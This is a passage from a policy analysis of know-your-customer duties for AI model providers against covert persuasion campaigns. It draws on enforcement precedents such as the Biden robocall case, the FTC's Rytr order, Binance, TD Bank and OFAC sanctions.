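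The provider can supervise resellers and builders through its contracts. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators already require large firms to reserve the right to inspect their business partners and to act against violations. Contracts can also undermine the provider's duty by passing liability to someone else. According to a model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), frontier developers routinely do this to the businesses that use their models. A KYC law should therefore prevent a provider from making resellers reimburse it for fines that result from the provider's own failures.

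Builders deserve particular attention when their software uses several models. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents based on other companies' models, so that nobody can tell which one arranged an unlawful connection to a defence contractor's network. An application could also split a campaign among several models, so that each provider saw only an innocent-looking fragment and only the builder could record the whole job and connect it to a customer.

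Even with records, each company may know too little to be suspicious. Tuch suggests encouraging gatekeepers who work on the same transaction to pool their information. A reseller might know that its customer works for a mining company, while the provider knows that the same customer is making up fake local residents. The law should protect resellers and providers from lawsuits when they share information about a specific account, but limit what they can share about anyone else.

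The provider's duties can also fall on businesses that host or retrain open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a framework that would make commercial distributors, cloud hosts and fine-tuning companies liable for foreseeable harm when their safeguards are defective or missing. For persuasion, the most important of these is the company that trains an open model to be more persuasive and sells access to it. That company should be held responsible even though somebody else trained the original model.

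### Fixed costs and small providers

The example so far has included a cost of $300 per customer, but a compliance programme also has costs that hardly depend on the provider's size, such as software, legal advice and a responsible officer. Suppose these come to $500,000 a year, and each customer still brings in $2,000 before the cost of checks.

| Business customers | Fixed cost per customer | Total cost per customer | Left from $2,000 |
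|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5 | $305 | $1,695 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $800 | $1,200 |
| 500 | $1,000 | $1,300 | $700 |
| 200 | $2,500 | $2,800 | −$800 |

Under the duty, a provider with fewer than about 295 customers would lose money, while a large provider would hardly be affected and might welcome the loss of competitors. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, raises a similar concern that making platforms review everything users post could deter new companies from entering the market because of the legal risk and cost.

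Spier and Van Loo are less worried, citing a study of hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980 in which greater liability risk led to roughly 20 percent more small corporations in the American economy. But the economists who did the study thought large companies were moving dangerous work into small firms to avoid liability, which makes the finding less reassuring. A small firm with $200,000 in the bank cannot pay a $1 million penalty, so the penalty does not deter it much. A large provider could likewise leave its riskiest political customers to a tiny reseller that would go bankrupt after the first fine.

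For the same reason, exempting small providers would be a mistake. A better rule would let them use a shared verification service and a standard set of questions, which would turn much of the fixed cost into a fee per customer. If that brought the fixed cost down to $50,000, the provider with 200 customers would pay $550 for each one and keep $1,450. Regulators could base fines on revenue, but they would also need the power to stop a small firm from selling bulk access, since a fine would do little to deter a firm with no money.

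## What enforcement has achieved in comparable fields

No regulator appears to have punished a model provider for failing to identify who was behind a persuasion campaign, but regulators have punished phone companies, banks, a cryptocurrency exchange and one AI writing tool for comparable failures, with mixed results. The closest precedent is the enforcement over phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

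### The cloned voice of President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, and his father paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI-generated voices.

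Kramer then hired a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, and told it to display the phone number of a former state party chair who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using equipment belonging to Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Lingo Telecom, a carrier that served Life, put 3,978 of the calls on the public phone network.

American carriers must send internet-based calls with a signed statement of what they know about the caller. Level A means the carrier can identify its customer and has verified that the customer may use the displayed number. At level B, it has identified the customer but not verified the number, and at level C it has no relationship with the caller. Lingo marked Kramer's calls as level A, which made other carriers less likely to block them.

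The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes Lingo's basis for doing so as a one-page tick-box form from 2021, in which Life promised to identify its own customers and verify their numbers. Lingo had researched Life and carried its calls for 16 years, but it never checked whether Life was keeping that promise, so it didn't know who Life's customers were. A model provider that sells through a reseller could easily make the same mistake.

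The FCC proposed fining Lingo Telecom $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls the agency had verified. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed amount, payable in four instalments. The FCC did not have to prove that the calls kept any voter at home, because the violation was Lingo's false A-level attestation of the caller ID.

ElevenLabs was the nearest thing to a model provider in this case, and the FCC did not fine it. An identity check would have given ElevenLabs the name of Kramer's acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans. It could have learned about Kramer only by asking the magician whom he was working for.

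### What Lingo had to change

The FCC's *Order* (2024) sets out a 36-month compliance plan that requires Lingo to appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and report any breach within 15 days. Before selling the kind of bulk connection that Life used, Lingo must obtain a business customer's legal name, registration, tax number and address, with supporting records, and check what the business does. It must also confirm that the person placing the order has authority to act for the company and that no court or regulator has found against the customer over robocalls. It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls.

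Life would probably have passed most of these checks, since it was a real company with a long history. The plan does not require Lingo to ask who owns a customer or which client a set of calls is for. Lingo may now use level A only for numbers it has itself given to the caller. This much simpler term would have made the difference in New Hampshire, because Lingo had not given anyone the party chair's number. For AI, this suggests that verifying one important claim can be more useful than collecting extensive information about the customer.

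Lingo must get more information from other carriers that send it calls. Those carriers have to show that they respond when investigators trace a call and that their contracts prohibit unlawful traffic. A model provider could reasonably demand the same from resellers.

In *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, FCC commissioner Simington (2024) accepted the case against Lingo but criticized how the agency had made it. He argued that the FCC had never told carriers what a proper customer check involved, and that Lingo had probably followed industry standards. He called the case "back-door rulemaking through enforcement" and urged the FCC to write clear rules at once. An AI provider would have the same complaint if it were fined for neglecting "reasonable" checks that no rule describes.

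The settlement may have fixed the false statements without making Lingo much more selective about the calls it carries. In April 2025 the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force's *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025), from a group of 51 attorneys general, accused Lingo of still carrying suspected illegal robocalls. A monitoring company had captured 120 suspicious calls from Lingo in the previous six months. All were labelled level C, meaning that Lingo had received them unsigned from someone else and no longer vouched for such calls. These are accusations rather than findings, and the sample is tiny.

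The national figures are not encouraging either. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021, the year the signing rules took effect, and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and the number of calls might have risen faster without the rules.

### The consultant who has not paid

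The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for displaying somebody else's number with intent to defraud and cause harm. The cloned voice was evidence of his intent, but the false number made the calls illegal under the law the FCC used.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had admitted arranging the calls but told the jury that he wanted to warn people about AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he also argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll. The national party had not authorised the primary's date, and Biden was not on the ballot.

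Three voters had more success in civil court, where they sued with the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, under the Voting Rights Act, two New Hampshire election laws and a federal law on automated calls. Life and Voice Broadcasting settled by agreeing to a compliance plan. Kramer never appeared, and in November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct nationwide. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the voters or the FCC.

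The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains a Supreme Court decision from June, under which an FCC fine does not bind anyone until the Justice Department wins a jury trial. Until then, the recipient can refuse to pay without accruing interest, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against them. The Justice Department has five years from the FCC's order to sue, so it has until September 2029 in Kramer's case.

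Lingo's $1 million, by contrast, became an enforceable debt as soon as the company signed the settlement. A company that needs its regulator's goodwill has more reason to settle than a consultant with a grievance. This supports putting a duty on model providers, but a large provider could also decide to wait for a jury trial. A legislature that copied the FCC's system should expect fewer companies to pay promptly now that the Court has said they don't have to.

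### Phone companies after Lingo

In February 2025 the FCC proposed fining the carrier Telnyx $4.5 million, its first proposed fine for failing to know the customer rather than for falsely signing calls. *FCC Proposes First-of-its-Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider*, a law firm's alert, describes calls made over two days in February 2024 by a fictitious FCC "Fraud Prevention Team". According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025), the customers paid in Bitcoin and gave fake names and addresses, which Telnyx collected but did nothing to corroborate.

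Telnyx argued in its *Notice of Apparent Liability*, a response to the FCC's notice of the same name, that the rule requires only effective measures and that the FCC had turned it into strict liability for one brief evasion by a sophisticated criminal. Commissioner Simington dissented because he thought the agency could no longer impose fines without a jury, according to *FCC Proposes First-of-its-Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025). The Supreme Court's June decision has since greatly weakened that objection. The FCC appears not to have made a final ruling on Telnyx.

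In April 2026, the FCC began the rulemaking that Simington had wanted. The draft text, in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), cites banking law and the Lingo settlement as models. Carriers would collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. They would also ask high-volume customers which internet address the calls would come from and what the service was for, with "political campaign" among the suggested answers.

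Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) describes the warning signs under consideration, including a virtual office, a broken website, and a dormant account that suddenly sends a large number of calls. The FCC also asked whether carriers that use effective automated checks should get a safe harbour. The law firm, which advises the industry, objects that the proposal never defines "high-volume" and that carriers would have to hold sensitive records for years.

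The proposed base penalty is $2,500 per call. The FCC preferred this to a penalty per customer, which would be the same for ten calls as for ten million. The 2,000 calls it verified in the Lingo case would bring a penalty of $5 million. But charging $2,500 for each text from a model would be absurd, since a million fake comments, which cost about $900 to generate in the earlier example, would bring a penalty of $2.5 billion.

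The proposal appeared in the Federal Register in May but had not become a final rule by early December. In November the FCC adopted a narrower measure that requires internet phone companies to get new national security certifications before they have direct access to American numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

### Rytr and the means of deception

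Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of an unfair practice and of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that makes a company liable for equipping others to deceive. The complaint said the tool invented details that the user never supplied. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* explains the alleged harm to shoppers who relied on the reviews and to honest competitors who lost business.

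The FTC thought the "likely only use" of Rytr's feature was to help subscribers post fake reviews in bulk, Broadband Breakfast reported. Rytr settled without admitting liability and paid no fine. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025) explains that the company had posted no reviews itself, but that the order barred it from offering any service that generated them.

The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They argued that the theory applies to a supplier that makes a misrepresentation for others to pass on, and that Rytr had made none. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* sets out this objection. A customer could also use the feature honestly, to draft a review of something she had bought.

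The dissent became the FTC's position within about a year. On 22 December 2025, Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other sitting commissioner, set the order aside. According to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025), they concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI Action Plan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC as saying it should not condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

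Rytr's technology is closer to AI persuasion than Lingo's is. A fake review is a short text from an invented person that hides who is behind it, so it would satisfy the joint definition of a covert campaign proposed earlier. But the FTC's order made Rytr withdraw the review tool from everyone instead of requiring it to find out why some subscribers wanted so many reviews.

A KYC duty would avoid the dissenters' main argument, because the provider would answer for its own failure to ask questions rather than for a tool that someone might misuse. It would still face the complaint about innovation, and a future FTC could not easily base such a duty on the theory the agency has just narrowed. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the agency to want evidence of actual consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair, and such evidence is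 hard to produce for a political campaign. The FTC changed its view after its commissioners changed, so the new view may not last, but a statutory duty would be safer than one that depends on who sits at the FTC.

### Binance and TD Bank

Until August 2021, a customer could open an account at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, with only an email address. Binance was subject to American rules because it served many Americans, but it did not register with the Treasury or run an adequate programme against money laundering. Its staff helped some of its most valuable American customers hide their locations. The Treasury counted more than 100,000 suspicious transactions that Binance had failed to report, some involving terrorist groups, ransomware and child sexual abuse material.

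In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, accept outside monitors and leave the American market. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and served four months in prison for failing to maintain a proper compliance programme. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Binance now verifies its customers, but dirty money has continued to reach it. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in November 2025 that at least $408 million had flowed to Binance accounts over the previous year from Huione, a Cambodian group that the US Treasury considers a major money launderer. Much of that money arrived while the monitors were in place.

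TD Bank had a compliance programme but kept its budget nearly flat while the bank grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92 percent of transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts. The leader of one network gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards.

A banking regulator capped the total assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion, which probably hurt TD more than the penalty of about $3.1 billion. The business could not grow until it had repaired its controls, and TD expected to spend around $500 million on those repairs in 2025 alone. A ban on accepting new bulk customers would have a similar effect on a model provider.

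Binance's sign-up process was more like a model provider's than TD Bank's was. But both cases relied on lasting transaction records, which AI persuasion lacks. Investigators could calculate that TD had ignored 92 percent of its transactions because TD still had a record of all of them. If a model provider deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can calculate what share of its customers' requests it failed to examine over six years.

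### Sanctions on influence operators

American sanctions already bar model providers from serving certain influence operators. On 31 December 2024 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, accusing both of trying to interfere in the 2024 election. It said the Moscow centre had used generative AI to produce disinformation for a network of at least 100 fake news sites, and that Russian military intelligence had provided money and direction. The centre ran the AI tools on its own server, partly to avoid hosting companies that might block it.

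The CopyCop network set up more than 300 new sites in 2025, after US sanctions. Sanctions can freeze an operator's American assets and deter Americans from helping it, but they have little effect on a group that runs an open-weight model in Moscow.

For providers, the ban is stricter than most of the liability rules discussed so far, because ignorance of the customer's identity is no defence. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The ban also covers any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half, even if the company itself is not listed. No regulation specifies exactly how an AI provider should check for this. A provider that knows only a customer's email address and card number risks violating the ban.

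In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC nearly $3 million over 1,339 apparent sanctions violations, after its software and services reached sanctioned customers, mostly in Russia and Crimea. Many of these customers had bought through resellers, and Microsoft did not have complete information about who they were. Its screening also missed some names in Cyrillic and companies owned by sanctioned people. Microsoft reported the violations itself and improved its checks, which kept the penalty far below the maximum.

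Congress has barred the president from using these emergency powers to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. OFAC's regulations limit this exception to material that already exists when the transaction takes place, and exclude substantive changes to that material and marketing advice. On that reading, an American may import a sanctioned group's finished article, but a provider may not have its model write a new one for the group.

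The boundary is less clear when the model only edits. In 2003 OFAC told an engineering society that it needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors. Publishers sued the following year, and OFAC responded with a general licence that allowed ordinary publishing work but not work for the governments concerned. In 2020, courts also relied partly on the exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A provider whose model had only corrected a sanctioned writer's grammar could therefore argue that the exception applied, but relying on that argument would be risky.

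### Does knowing the customer reduce crime?

Fining banks for breaking the rules does not show that the rules work. Critics usually begin with how little criminal money the authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of laundered money worldwide, probably about 0.2 percent. Europol estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

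Complying with anti-money-laundering rules costs far more than the authorities recover from criminals. LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated that financial institutions worldwide spent $206 billion on compliance in 2023, though the company sells compliance software and benefits from a high estimate. Pol (2020) calculated in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

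These ratios rest on weak figures. Nobody can observe the total amount of laundered money, and *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018) argues that existing estimates are too poor to judge the system by. The cost estimates are uncertain too. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 American banks and found that compliance made up about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

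Seizures would also be the wrong measure of a KYC rule's effect even if the figures were perfect, because they don't count the crime the rule deters. Suppose criminals in one country would earn $100 million a year without the rule, and the rule deters a fifth of that. If the police seize $100,000 of the remaining $80 million, the seizure rate is 0.125 percent. If the rule had deterred nothing, the same seizure would give a rate of 0.1 percent. The two rates are almost the same, although the rule prevented $20 million of crime in the first case.

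Deterrence is difficult to study, but a few researchers have managed it. In Colombia, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that tighter anti-money-laundering rules in 2008 reduced bank deposits in areas with heavy drug trafficking, which suggests that traffickers changed what they did with their money. The affected banks then lent less elsewhere, and small firms suffered. The study does not establish that drug sales fell.

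The US property market offers a closer test of how people respond to losing their anonymity. From 2016 the Treasury required title insurers in certain counties to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Hundtofte and Rantala found that such purchases fell by about 70 percent. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi later found no clear effect from the same policy, which they linked to weak checking and enforcement. If the second study is right, requiring companies to name their owners achieves little when nobody verifies the names.

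The identity checks that firms are required to make can differ greatly from the ones they actually make. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. A regulator could test AI resellers in the same way for very little money.

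Investigators find banks' records useful. In a Government Accountability Office survey, 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that the records help solve open cases, but much weaker evidence on whether the whole system is worth its cost.

### Persuasion leaves no ledger

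Several lessons from these fields apply to model providers without much adjustment. The Lingo case shows that a regulator can penalise a company for a false assurance without measuring the effect on voters. Telnyx and the property study suggest that unverified names are almost useless. Simington's objection is a good reason to publish the required checks before fining anyone, and the sanctions case against Microsoft is a good reason to apply those checks to resellers.

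The methods for finding and measuring wrongdoing transfer less well to AI providers, because these methods rely on phone companies and banks automatically recording what passes through them and where it goes next.

| What investigators need | Phone calls | Money | AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route | Each carrier has a record, and an industry group traces calls back | Each bank records who paid and who received | The provider's log ends when the customer copies the text |
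| The amount | Number of calls | Sum of money | Number of texts, which says little about their effect |
| A clear violation | A false number or signature | Unreported or unmonitored transactions | Depends on what the audience is told, which the provider may never see |
| Something to recover | Fines and damages only | Some of the money | Nothing, since nobody can confiscate a changed opinion |

Enforcement depends most on whether a message's route can be traced back to its sender. Within ten days of the New Hampshire robocalls, the industry's tracing group had told the FCC that they came from the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo then identified its customer as Life Corporation, which led investigators to Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls. Nobody could trace a fake Facebook comment that way, because the text carries no reliable sign of which model produced it, and the person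 who posted it may have copied it from someone else.

A provider could create a partial substitute by keeping a coded fingerprint of each long output from a bulk account after deleting the text. An investigator who found a suspicious article could then ask several providers whether their models had written it, much as the phone industry traces a call. But changing a few words would defeat an exact match, and looser matching would produce false alarms. Anyone who obtained the fingerprints could test whether a particular customer had generated a text they already had, so the provider would need to protect the fingerprints almost as carefully as the text itself. Short comments would be nearly impossible to trace, since many customers might generate the same sentence, such as "This tax will cost us our jobs."
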